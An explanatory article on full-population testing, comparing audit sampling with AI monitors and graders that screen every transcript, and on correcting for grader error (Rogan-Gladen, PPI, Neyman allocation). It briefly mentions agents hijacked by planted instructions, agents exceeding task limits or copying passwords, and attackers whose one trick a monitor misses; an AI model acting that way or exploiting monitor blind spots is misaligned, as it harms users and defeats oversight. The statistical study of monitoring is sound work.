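# Full-population testing with automated graders as an alternative to sampling

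## Audit samples, full-population tests and automated graders

Full-population testing means applying a test to every item in a set of records instead of to a sample. The term comes from financial auditing. For much of the twentieth century, auditors examined a selection of invoices or payments and drew conclusions about the rest, but software now lets them check every entry in a company's books. Some AI developers similarly use classifiers and other AI models to screen every conversation with their systems, or every action an AI agent takes, for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. In both fields, the software makes mistakes, and people have time to investigate only a small part of what it flags.

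A check's population is the full set of items it should cover, such as a year's transactions or a month's conversations.

### What auditors test, and why they took samples

An auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 1101* (2010), the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to influence someone who relies on the statements.

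Each figure in the statements is made up of many items. A sales total may be the sum of a million invoices. To test one invoice, an auditor might look for the customer's order, the dispatch note and the payment, and check that they agree with the recorded sale. Auditors also test controls, the company's own safeguards, such as a rule that a manager approves every payment above some limit. To test that rule, the auditor checks whether the approval took place.

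Auditors have long disagreed about how many items they should examine. According to an 1892 textbook quoted in Maltby and Chandler's history in *Auditing*, some thought their duty ended with comparing the balance sheet to the books, others thought they should trace every transaction back to its source, and most practical men were somewhere in between. Maltby and Chandler also report accounting scholar Michael Power's argument that auditors had been testing selectively for about thirty years before their textbooks discussed it, and that the scientific language of sampling, which arrived in the 1930s, served to justify a saving they had already made.

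Cost is still the official reason for sampling. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, weighs the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. If that trade-off does not justify accepting some uncertainty, auditors must examine all the data, which the PCAOB considers seldom necessary. But ACCA, an international accountancy body, teaches its students that testing every item can be right when a population consists of a few high-value items, or when the risk is significant and other procedures would not give enough evidence.

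Auditors currently use small samples. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, compared the methods of seven large firms in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. The firms' calculators gave sample sizes of between 71 and 79 items for a high-risk balance of £31.5 million with no other evidence to rely on. For a control that operates many times a day, sample sizes ranged from 10 to 60, and most firms planned on finding no failures. The FRC found that sampling was still prevalent despite the introduction of data analytics, partly because some companies cannot supply good enough data for the software.

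### Two kinds of risk

AS 2315 divides the auditor's uncertainty into sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same test in the same way to every item. It shrinks as the sample grows. A sample can make a faulty balance look sound, which may lead to a wrong opinion, or make a sound balance look faulty, which usually leads to extra work.

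Non-sampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. The auditor may have picked a test that cannot find the problem. The PCAOB's example is writing to customers to confirm the debts in the ledger, which will not reveal debts that the ledger leaves out. Or the auditor may hold the faulty document and fail to notice the fault. The PCAOB makes the consequence explicit: an auditor may apply a procedure to all transactions and still fail to detect a material misstatement. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

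### What a clean sample leaves open

An advantage of sampling risk is that it is easy to calculate. If an auditor draws *n* items at random from a large population in which a share *p* is bad, the chance that none of them is bad is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 60, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 60 would contain at least one bad item more than 95% of the time. This is what an auditor means by 95% confidence, after a clean sample, that the rate is no higher than 4.9%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

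The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes these limits for auditors. The first two columns below come from McGraw Hill's reproduction, *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. The third applies the rates to a population of a million.

| Items drawn, none bad | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Bad items that could remain in a million |
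|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |

A single bad item among the 60 would push the limit up to 7.7%.

A sample can be sufficient for many audit purposes even if it leaves 49,000 errors possible. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who wants strong assurance from a test of a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or slightly less, and 60 items without a failure are just about enough to support that. When testing amounts of money, the auditor projects the error found in the sample to the whole population. If the auditor tests every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items, the projected overstatement is $60,000, which the auditor then compares with the largest misstatement tolerable in the accounts.

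Auditors have also designed their samples to catch the errors that matter most to them. Monetary unit sampling selects individual dollars or pounds from the balance, so a £50,000 invoice is fifty times as likely to be picked as a £1,000 one. Stringer, who wanted the method for his audit firm, developed it with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. According to the National Academies, they needed a procedure that would support a reasonable inference even when the sample contained no errors. The usual formulas estimate uncertainty from the spread of the errors in the sample, which is zero when there are none.

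A random sample can be good for estimating how common a fault is but nearly useless for finding the individual cases when they are rare. Suppose 100 items in a million are bad, a rate of 0.01%. A random sample of 60 will miss all of them 99.4% of the time, and a sample of 500 will miss all of them about 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, the auditor must draw about 30,000 items, and that sample would contain only three of the 100 on average. Checking every item is therefore attractive where each case matters by itself, as with a payment to a fraudster or an AI agent that copies passwords it should not touch.

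### How an audit analytic works

Audit data analytics is software that analyses a client's complete accounting records to produce audit evidence. *Using audit data analytics in performing a risk assessment procedure* (Journal of Accountancy, 2017) includes an excerpt from the AICPA's guide to its use. The excerpt begins with planning, in which the auditor decides which accounts to examine, why, and with which technique.

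1. The auditor obtains the complete ledger from the client's accounting system. This can be slow. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling*, a 2025 article in favour of full-population testing, puts the effort of getting clean, complete and standardised data at 30–40% of the initial audit time in many cases.
2. The auditor reconciles the data, adding up the entries to see that they match the total in the accounts and looking for gaps or duplicates. If the extract omits a subsidiary, no later step will find anything wrong there.
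3. The software applies a rule or a score to each entry. A rule might ask whether the VAT is correct, or whether the amount is within the approver's limit. A score might measure how unusual an entry is beside all the others.
4. The software lists the entries that break the rule or score too high. Auditors call them exceptions.
5. People investigate the exceptions by pulling the documents and asking questions. If the first list shows that the rule itself was badly designed, the AICPA's guide has the auditor revise it and run it again. The guide also has a separate procedure for lists that come out very long.

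James Comito, who directed professional standards at an American audit firm, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Data analytics helps auditors gain deep insight* (2015) that programs can gather a great deal of information, but a knowledgeable auditor still has to decide whether it fits their expectations, and investigate further if it does not.

Accountancy Age describes a manufacturing company whose auditors used to sample only capital spending above a certain threshold. When they tested the whole year's register instead, they found that a misconfigured system had been recording many smaller purchases as assets when they should have been expenses. The article names neither the firm nor the client and gives no amounts. Testing everything may not have been necessary to find the fault. The old sample excluded small purchases, and if the fault was common among them, a modest random sample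 that included them would probably have found it too.

The same article includes an imagined statement from auditors to their clients, "We tested 100% of transactions for this control deficiency." Such a statement covers only the deficiency tested. Checking every invoice for correct VAT, for example, does not show whether the goods arrived. In a 1998 letter to the Journal of Accountancy, Charles Chazen objected that 100% testing could raise expectations of the audit to an unacceptable level. He pointed out that the standard audit report of the day described an examination "on a test basis".

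### The same procedure on AI transcripts

For AI systems, the item tested is usually a transcript, which records one conversation or agent run. It can include the user's messages, the model's replies, and the agent's commands and their results. A busy service produces far more transcripts than its staff could read.

The developer therefore has an automated grader check the items before the staff do. An automated grader is any rule, classifier or AI model that labels each item acceptable or suspect, so the VAT rule above is one. A monitor is an automated grader that reads an AI system's conversations or actions. Some monitors are text classifiers that a developer has trained on examples of, say, requests for help with weapons. Others are general-purpose language models with written instructions about what to look for, and these can follow a long agent run and explain their verdicts. An activation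 probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of the text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.

An item that the grader marks as suspect is a flag, the counterpart of an auditor's exception. People read the flagged transcripts and decide what happened. As in an audit, somebody first has to collect the logs, and should then reconcile them by comparing the number of transcripts that reached the grader with the number of sessions the service ran.

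### Measuring a grader

Suppose a grader reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are truly bad. The figures are invented.

| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the population that is truly bad, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly bad transcripts that the grader flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly good transcripts that the grader does not flag, here 9,780 out of 9,900, or 98.8%. The remaining 1.2% is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly bad, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. People often confuse precision with sensitivity, which divides the same 80 transcripts by the number of bad transcripts instead of the number of flags.

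Coverage, which the table does not show, is the share of the intended population that reaches the grader. If the service ran 10,500 sessions that month and 500 of them went through a tool that nobody had connected to the grader, coverage is about 95%, and the table leaves out those 500 sessions. The review budget is the number or share of items that people can check by hand. With a budget of 50 transcripts, reviewers would leave 150 of the 200 flagged transcripts unread.

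At first, a developer running such a grader sees only the right-hand column of the table, which shows 200 transcripts flagged and 9,800 passed. Reading all 200 flagged transcripts would separate the 80 correct flags from the 120 false ones and so give the precision. It would not give the sensitivity, because the 20 transcripts the grader missed are among the 9,800 it passed.

The 20 misses, the 120 false alarms and the 500 unseen sessions all belong to non-sampling risk, because the grader read every transcript it received. Non-sampling risk has no lookup table like the AICPA's. When an auditor or developer tests everything instead of a sample, sampling risk disappears, but non-sampling risk may change. The definition of sampling risk assumes the same test is applied to every item. A person who checks 60 invoices against the paperwork and a program that compares two fields in a million ledger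 entries are carrying out different tests, and the program's may well be weaker.

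## What a grader's errors do to a check of every item

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. It flags 80 of the bad transcripts and 9,999 of the good ones.

| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The grader checks every transcript, so there is no sampling risk. But it flags 1.008% of the transcripts when only 0.01% are bad, so the flag rate overstates the rate of bad transcripts by a factor of about 100.

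Grading more transcripts does not correct this error. If the developer had run the grader on a random 10,000, the flag rate would probably have come out within 0.2 percentage points of 1.008%. The margin would have been 0.06 points with 100,000, and it is zero with the whole million. As the check grows, the estimate converges on 1.008%, which is still the wrong number. D'Agostini and Esposito (2020), in *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests*, use terms from the science of measurement to explain that a bigger survey reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the test's error rates exactly.

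### Why most flags are false

Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are right, a precision of about 0.8%. That can seem odd for a grader that passes 99% of good transcripts. But the good transcripts outnumber the bad ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a 1% error rate among them swamps everything else. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the grader:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

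With the same grader and different prevalences, a million transcripts would give these results:

| Prevalence | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89,000 | 80,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 17,900 | 8,000 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10,790 | 800 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10,079 | 80 | 0.8% |

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells his example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate, the same proportions as in the million transcripts. Two decades later, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and only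 a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000.

Researchers who test monitors for AI agents can easily miss how false alarms swamp real ones when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in something they read. Where test sets mixed good and bad items, between 16% and 86% of the items were bad. One detector they trained themselves scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks bad items above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. If 1 session in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that 0.4% of its alarms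 were real.

Even with the attack rate held at 2%, that detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the good sessions were hard cases that resembled attacks. A grader's specificity is an average over the good items it grades, so it can drop if users take up an innocent new habit that looks suspicious.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that look for fabricated citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were fabricated, 24 of every 25 entries GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms. Prevalence does not change which of two graders ranks higher, though, because the ranking depends on the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate. In the million transcripts that ratio is 80, so a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by 80, which raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 126.

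Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when bad items are rare. The grader in the example mislabels 10,019 transcripts, which makes it 99.0% accurate, but a grader that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about AI judges that accept nearly every answer.

### Working back from the flag rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a widely used remedy in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. Flags come from two sources, bad items that the grader catches and good items that it gets wrong:

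flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the million transcripts, this is (0.010079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000079 / 0.79 = 0.0001, or 100 bad transcripts.

If all million transcripts were good, a grader with 99% specificity should raise about 10,000 false alarms. It raised 10,079 flags, 79 more than that. Replacing a good transcript with a bad one adds 0.79 flags on average, because the grader flags 80% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones. The 79 extra flags therefore imply 100 bad transcripts (79 ÷ 0.79).

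The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's *J*. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags good and bad items equally often. When *J* is 0, the flag rate does not depend on prevalence, and the correction is undefined.

### How a small error in specificity ruins the estimate

The surplus of 79 flags is tiny compared with the 10,000 the developer has to subtract. If the developer believes the specificity is 99.05% when it is really 99%, they will subtract 9,500 expected false alarms instead of 10,000, and the estimate rises to about 730 bad transcripts. If they believe it is 98.95%, they will subtract 10,500 and get about minus 530. Mistakes about sensitivity change the estimate much less here. Believing it is 70% or 90% instead of 80% would give 114 or 89 bad transcripts.

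To measure specificity, people have to label good transcripts by hand and count how many the grader flags. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.05 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 152,000 labelled good transcripts (0.99 × 0.01 × (1.96 / 0.0005)²), which is still too few for this example. The last column below comes from Rogan and Gladen's variance formula.

| Good transcripts labelled | Margin on specificity | Margin on the estimate of 100 bad transcripts |
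|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.6 points | ±7,800 |
| 10,000 | ±0.2 points | ±2,500 |
| 152,000 | ±0.05 points | ±680 |
| 6,100,000 | ±0.008 points | ±270 |

The last row needs six times as many labelled transcripts as the service produced. The margin stays wide even in that row because the number of false alarms varies by chance, and another million transcripts might easily give 9,800 or 10,200.

People could do better without the grader. If they read 152,000 transcripts chosen at random and judged them all correctly, they could expect to find about 15 bad ones and would estimate that there were 100 in total, give or take roughly 50.

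The correction can be imprecise even when the condition is common. In a health survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The estimate of the test's specificity came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

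A large survey does not make up for a small validation study. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss a Spanish survey in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The best estimate of the test's specificity was 100%, but it could have been as low as 96.5%. Correcting for the test's errors gives a prevalence of about 6% if specificity was 100%, but only about 2% if it was 96.5%. Izbicki and colleagues object that the usual Rogan-Gladen interval treats the error rates as known and is therefore far too narrow. An early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. Its revised estimate was 1.2%, or 2.8% after weighting for demographics, but *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis with a range of 0% to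 2.1%.

### Correcting the scores of AI judges

Several groups have recently applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI models that grade the answers of other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's scores and its error rates. The paper simulates a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that grades 1,000 answers, with 200 human labels for calibration. Intervals around the raw score hardly ever contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Grading more answers reduces the uncertainty from the judge's scores but not the uncertainty from calibration, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also points out.

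A grader may still make errors even when the calibration labels reveal none. For *MemoReason* (2026), a study of how models reason from a given text, a person checked the AI judge on 200 examples and agreed with it every time. The paper gives 98.2% as the lower limit for the judge's accuracy on both matching and non-matching answers. The true limits must be somewhat lower, because the 200 examples were split between the two. For a grader reading a million transcripts, a specificity of 98.2% would mean 18,000 false alarms.

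The correction sometimes produces impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI recommenders suggest items that are not in the catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100%, which the paper treats as a sign that the calibration had failed. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, uses a judge that flags too much. It reports the uncorrected rates as its main result and the corrected ones as a side calculation.

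A developer with some human labels could ignore the judge and treat the labels as an ordinary random sample. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when using the judge as well makes the estimate more precise. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, and for all seven the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier benchmark, one judge met the formula's requirement. The judge must be much more accurate when faults are rare. For the million transcripts, the formula requires a false-positive rate below about half the prevalence, or roughly 1 in 21,000, and the grader's rate is 1 in 100.

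Other corrections use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's raw score and subtracts its average error on a random subset that people have labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, given large enough samples. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes by estimating one model's win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the possible range. The best methods, including a tuned version called PPI++, had intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight. For the million transcripts, it would rely almost entirely on the human labels, and its interval would be less than 1% narrower than one based on those labels alone.

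### When the calibration set does not resemble the traffic

PPI needs a labelled set with the same share of bad items as the traffic. That is awkward when bad items are rare, because a random 10,000 of the million transcripts would contain only one on average. A developer who wants to measure sensitivity has to add bad examples from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when prevalence differs between the two sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a rival method, but reports that the method's estimates were off by as much as 0.14 when the mix changed, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. In tests without such a shift, however, the rival method's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's.

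Rogan-Gladen still assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, and there is good reason to doubt that. The hard cases that Abbasi and colleagues mixed in were all good sessions, yet they changed the false-positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's error rate was 2% on the film catalogue and 22% on Amazon's. Researchers often have no way to check whether the error rates are the same in both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to compare 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. Some pairs were written entirely by people, but the calibration set contained no such pairs, and the paper calls its assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

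*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions, using 48 labelled items for each. The corrected difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +20. According to the paper, a larger calibration set would narrow that interval, but the link between the labelled items and the target would remain an assumption.

A bad assumption can also produce a confident wrong answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but one AI judge's raw scores put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of calibration labels widened the deficit to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3, with a *J*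 of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, and the correction divides any mismatch in calibration by *J*. Calibrating each model separately removed the confident error but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing any calibration between them, and making weaker claims when the figures differ. A developer shares calibration when it calibrates a monitor on one model's transcripts and uses the same error rates for that model's successor.

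### Finding, counting and certifying

To find bad transcripts, the grader needs high sensitivity and few enough flags for people to read, but nobody needs to know its exact error rates. Reviewers who read all 10,079 flagged transcripts would find 80 bad ones, while 10,079 transcripts drawn at random would contain about one. A precision of 0.8% can therefore be acceptable if there are enough reviewers. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* argues that sifting through more false positives is better than missing an attack, though this assumes that analysts have the time.

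A developer that has only the number of flags needs the grader's exact error rates to estimate how many transcripts are bad. If people read every flagged transcript, the estimate no longer depends on specificity. If they confirm 80 bad transcripts and the grader's sensitivity is 80%, they divide 80 by 0.8 and estimate a total of 100. Testing the grader on 100 known bad transcripts would measure its sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points, which puts the total between 91 and 111, before allowing for chance variation in how many the grader caught. The measured sensitivity may be much too high for real traffic if the developer staged the known bad transcripts or took them from cases that an earlier version of the grader caught.

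Certifying that there are none is harder still. Vets face this problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Proof would take a perfect test on every animal, so vets instead choose a low prevalence, called the "design prevalence", and estimate how likely their programme would be to find no cases if the disease were at least that common.

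Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a similar test for AI systems. The developer sets a limit on the failure rate, works out how many flags the grader would raise at that limit, and then lowers that number to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 1 bad transcript in 1,000. The grader would then raise about 10,790 flags, and it actually raised 10,079. To pass with that result, the developer would need about 57,000 hand-labelled good transcripts. Reading 3,000 random transcripts and finding none bad would support the same claim, and if 100 in a million were bad, there would be a 74% chance of finding none. Feng and colleagues also caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. Misjudging the error rates can also make a test dangerously lenient. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on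 Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on a tapeworm disease, warns that officials who underestimate a test's specificity will dismiss real infections as false alarms and may wrongly declare a region free of the disease.

Vets mostly avoid that problem by following up every positive until they have confirmed or dismissed it, which is why they usually treat specificity as perfect. The same follow-up makes a full check of transcripts much stronger. Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript and found nothing bad. If the grader catches 80% of bad transcripts and its misses are independent, the chance that it would miss both of two bad transcripts is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The developer could then be 95% confident that at most one bad transcript remained in the million, whereas a clean random sample of 10,000 would leave up to 300 possible at the same confidence. But independence is a strong assumption.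 If the bad transcripts all come from one attacker using one trick, the grader may well miss every one of them.

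## How to divide a limited budget of human reviews

Reviewers may not have time to read all 10,079 flagged transcripts. Suppose they can read only 1,000 of the million transcripts. They have the grader's verdict on every transcript and must choose which to read.

Statisticians call this design double sampling, or two-phase sampling. Every item gets a cheap test that makes mistakes, and some also get an expensive test that statisticians treat as correct. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein, who worked out how many items to put through each test for a given cost. In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed that if the first test influences which items get the second, the result will be biased unless the analysis accounts for that influence.

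### Weighting what the reviewers find

If the reviewers read 500 flagged transcripts and 500 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group, they would find about 4 bad transcripts among the flagged ones, because 80 of the 10,079 flagged transcripts are bad. They would probably find none among the unflagged ones, because they would have a 1% chance of finding any of the 20 bad transcripts the grader missed.

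Four bad transcripts in 1,000 would suggest 4,000 in the million, which is 40 times too many. Half of the reviews went to flags, which make up only 1% of the transcripts. The stratified estimator corrects for this by weighting the rate in each group by the group's share of the population:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged × bad rate among reviewed flags) + (share unflagged × bad rate among reviewed unflagged items)

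With these results, the estimate is 0.010079 × 4/500 + 0.989921 × 0/500 = 0.000081, or about 81 bad transcripts. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this calculation does not require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, because people reviewed samples from both groups.

The estimate is still very uncertain. If 500 reviews of unflagged transcripts find no misses, the developer can be 95% confident only that the grader missed at most about 5,900. If the reviewers found one miss, the estimate would rise from 81 to about 2,060.

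Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer and works even when there are no clear groups. It weights each reviewed item by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A reviewed flag had a 500 in 10,079 chance, so it stands for about 20 flags, while a reviewed unflagged transcript stands for about 1,980. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The chances of selection can be very unequal, as in monetary unit sampling, but the reviewers have to know them. None can be zero, because no reviewed transcript would stand for one that could never have been selected.

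Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used this approach to estimate how many passages about AI in American company filings describe AI that the company already uses. A small language model classified 26,279 passages three times each, and a passage counted as "operational" if at least two of the runs agreed. A person then checked 1,000 passages, of which Karasan had drawn 800 at random within groups:

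| Model's verdict | Passages | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 2,929 | 250 |
| Not operational, but at least one run disagreed | 447 | 200 |
| Not operational in any run | 22,703 | 350 |

Each checked passage in the last group represented about 65 passages on average. The other 200 checked passages had been deliberately selected in an earlier round, so Karasan counted them as representing only themselves.

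The model had classified 11.6% of passages as operational, and the audit raised the estimate to 16.5%, with an interval of 14.0% to 19.0%. The model had wrongly included about 590 passages and missed about 1,890. If the reviewer had checked only the passages the model called operational, the estimate would have fallen to about 9.4%, further from the corrected figure than the model's own count. Karasan's interval does not account for mistakes in the human labels, and a later AI-assisted review changed some of the labels on 68 of the first 200 passages. An alternative set of labels for 300 passages gave an estimate of 15.7%.

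### Neyman's rule

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that, for a fixed number of reviews, an estimate of prevalence is most precise when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. This is more precise than splitting the reviews evenly between flagged and unflagged transcripts. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) writes the rule as *m* ∝ *Nσ*. When every transcript is either good or bad and a share *p* of the group is bad, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half the transcripts are bad and close to zero when almost all are alike.

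For the million transcripts, the standard deviation is 0.0887 among flagged transcripts and 0.0045 among the rest. Multiplying each by its group's size gives about 890 and 4,450, so 83% of the reviews should go to unflagged transcripts. They vary much less, but there are 98 times as many of them.

| Division of 1,000 reviews | Flags read | Unflagged read | Bad transcripts found, on average | Standard error of the estimate of 100 |
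|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random from the whole million | 10 | 990 | 0.1 | 316 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 4.0 | 203 |
| Neyman's rule | 167 | 833 | 1.3 | 169 |
| Random flags only | 1,000 | 0 | 7.9 | Cannot estimate misses |

Dividing 1,000 reviews by Neyman's rule gives an estimate as precise as 3,500 random reviews would. About 43,000 reviews divided this way would match the precision of the 152,000 random reviews in the earlier example.

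A standard error of 169 is still too large for an estimate of 100 to be useful. It also averages over two very different outcomes. About 98% of the time, the 833 unflagged transcripts would include no misses, so the estimate would come entirely from the flags. In the other 2%, a single miss would add almost 1,200 to the estimate. Even when the sample included no misses, the 95% upper bound would be about 3,550 misses.

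Reviewers' own errors can also inflate the estimate. If they wrongly called 1 in 1,000 good transcripts bad, the estimate would rise by about 990 on average, ten times the true number of bad transcripts.

Using the grader to direct human reviews helps far more than using it to adjust the result of a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for combining AI ratings of every item with human ratings of a random subset. If the AI ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. For the same precision, adding more AI ratings cannot reduce the number of human reviews below 60, the unexplained 30% of 200. For the million transcripts, the flags explain only about 0.6% of the variation in which transcripts are bad, so PPI++ gained almost nothing from them. Using the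 same grader to divide the human reviews saves more than two thirds of them.

The gain from an unequal division is much smaller when the groups are less different. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the AI explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. The best division needs 94 human reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A poor division, with 150 in the first and 45 in the second, needs 195 for the same precision. But across a range of such examples, the best division needed at most 12.9% fewer reviews than sampling both groups at the same rate, and barely 2% fewer when the difference between the groups was moderate.

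### Dividing the reviews before anyone knows the error rates

Neyman's rule depends on the bad rate in each group, which is what the reviewers are trying to find out. One solution is a pilot, as in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, where people first check 10 items from every group and use the results to divide the rest of the budget. If all 10 items in a group were correct, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the group might get no more reviews, so the method adds half a correct item and half an incorrect one to each group's results.

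This pilot would not help much with the million transcripts. There is a 92% chance that all 10 flags and all 10 unflagged transcripts would be good. The two groups would then appear equally variable, and the reviewers would divide the remaining 980 reviews by group size alone. The flags would get about 20 reviews in total, when Neyman's rule calls for 167. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can be noisy enough to make Neyman's rule less efficient than an even split. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which proposes updating the division after each review, recommends a minimum number of reviews for every group and a public record of how the evaluator divided them.

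Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested several designs on data that people had already labelled in full. They hid the labels, revealed only those that each design asked for, and compared each estimate with the true answer. They recommend starting with a simple design that sorts the items into groups by the grader's score, divides the reviews among the groups in proportion to their size, and uses the stratified estimator. With ten score groups, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

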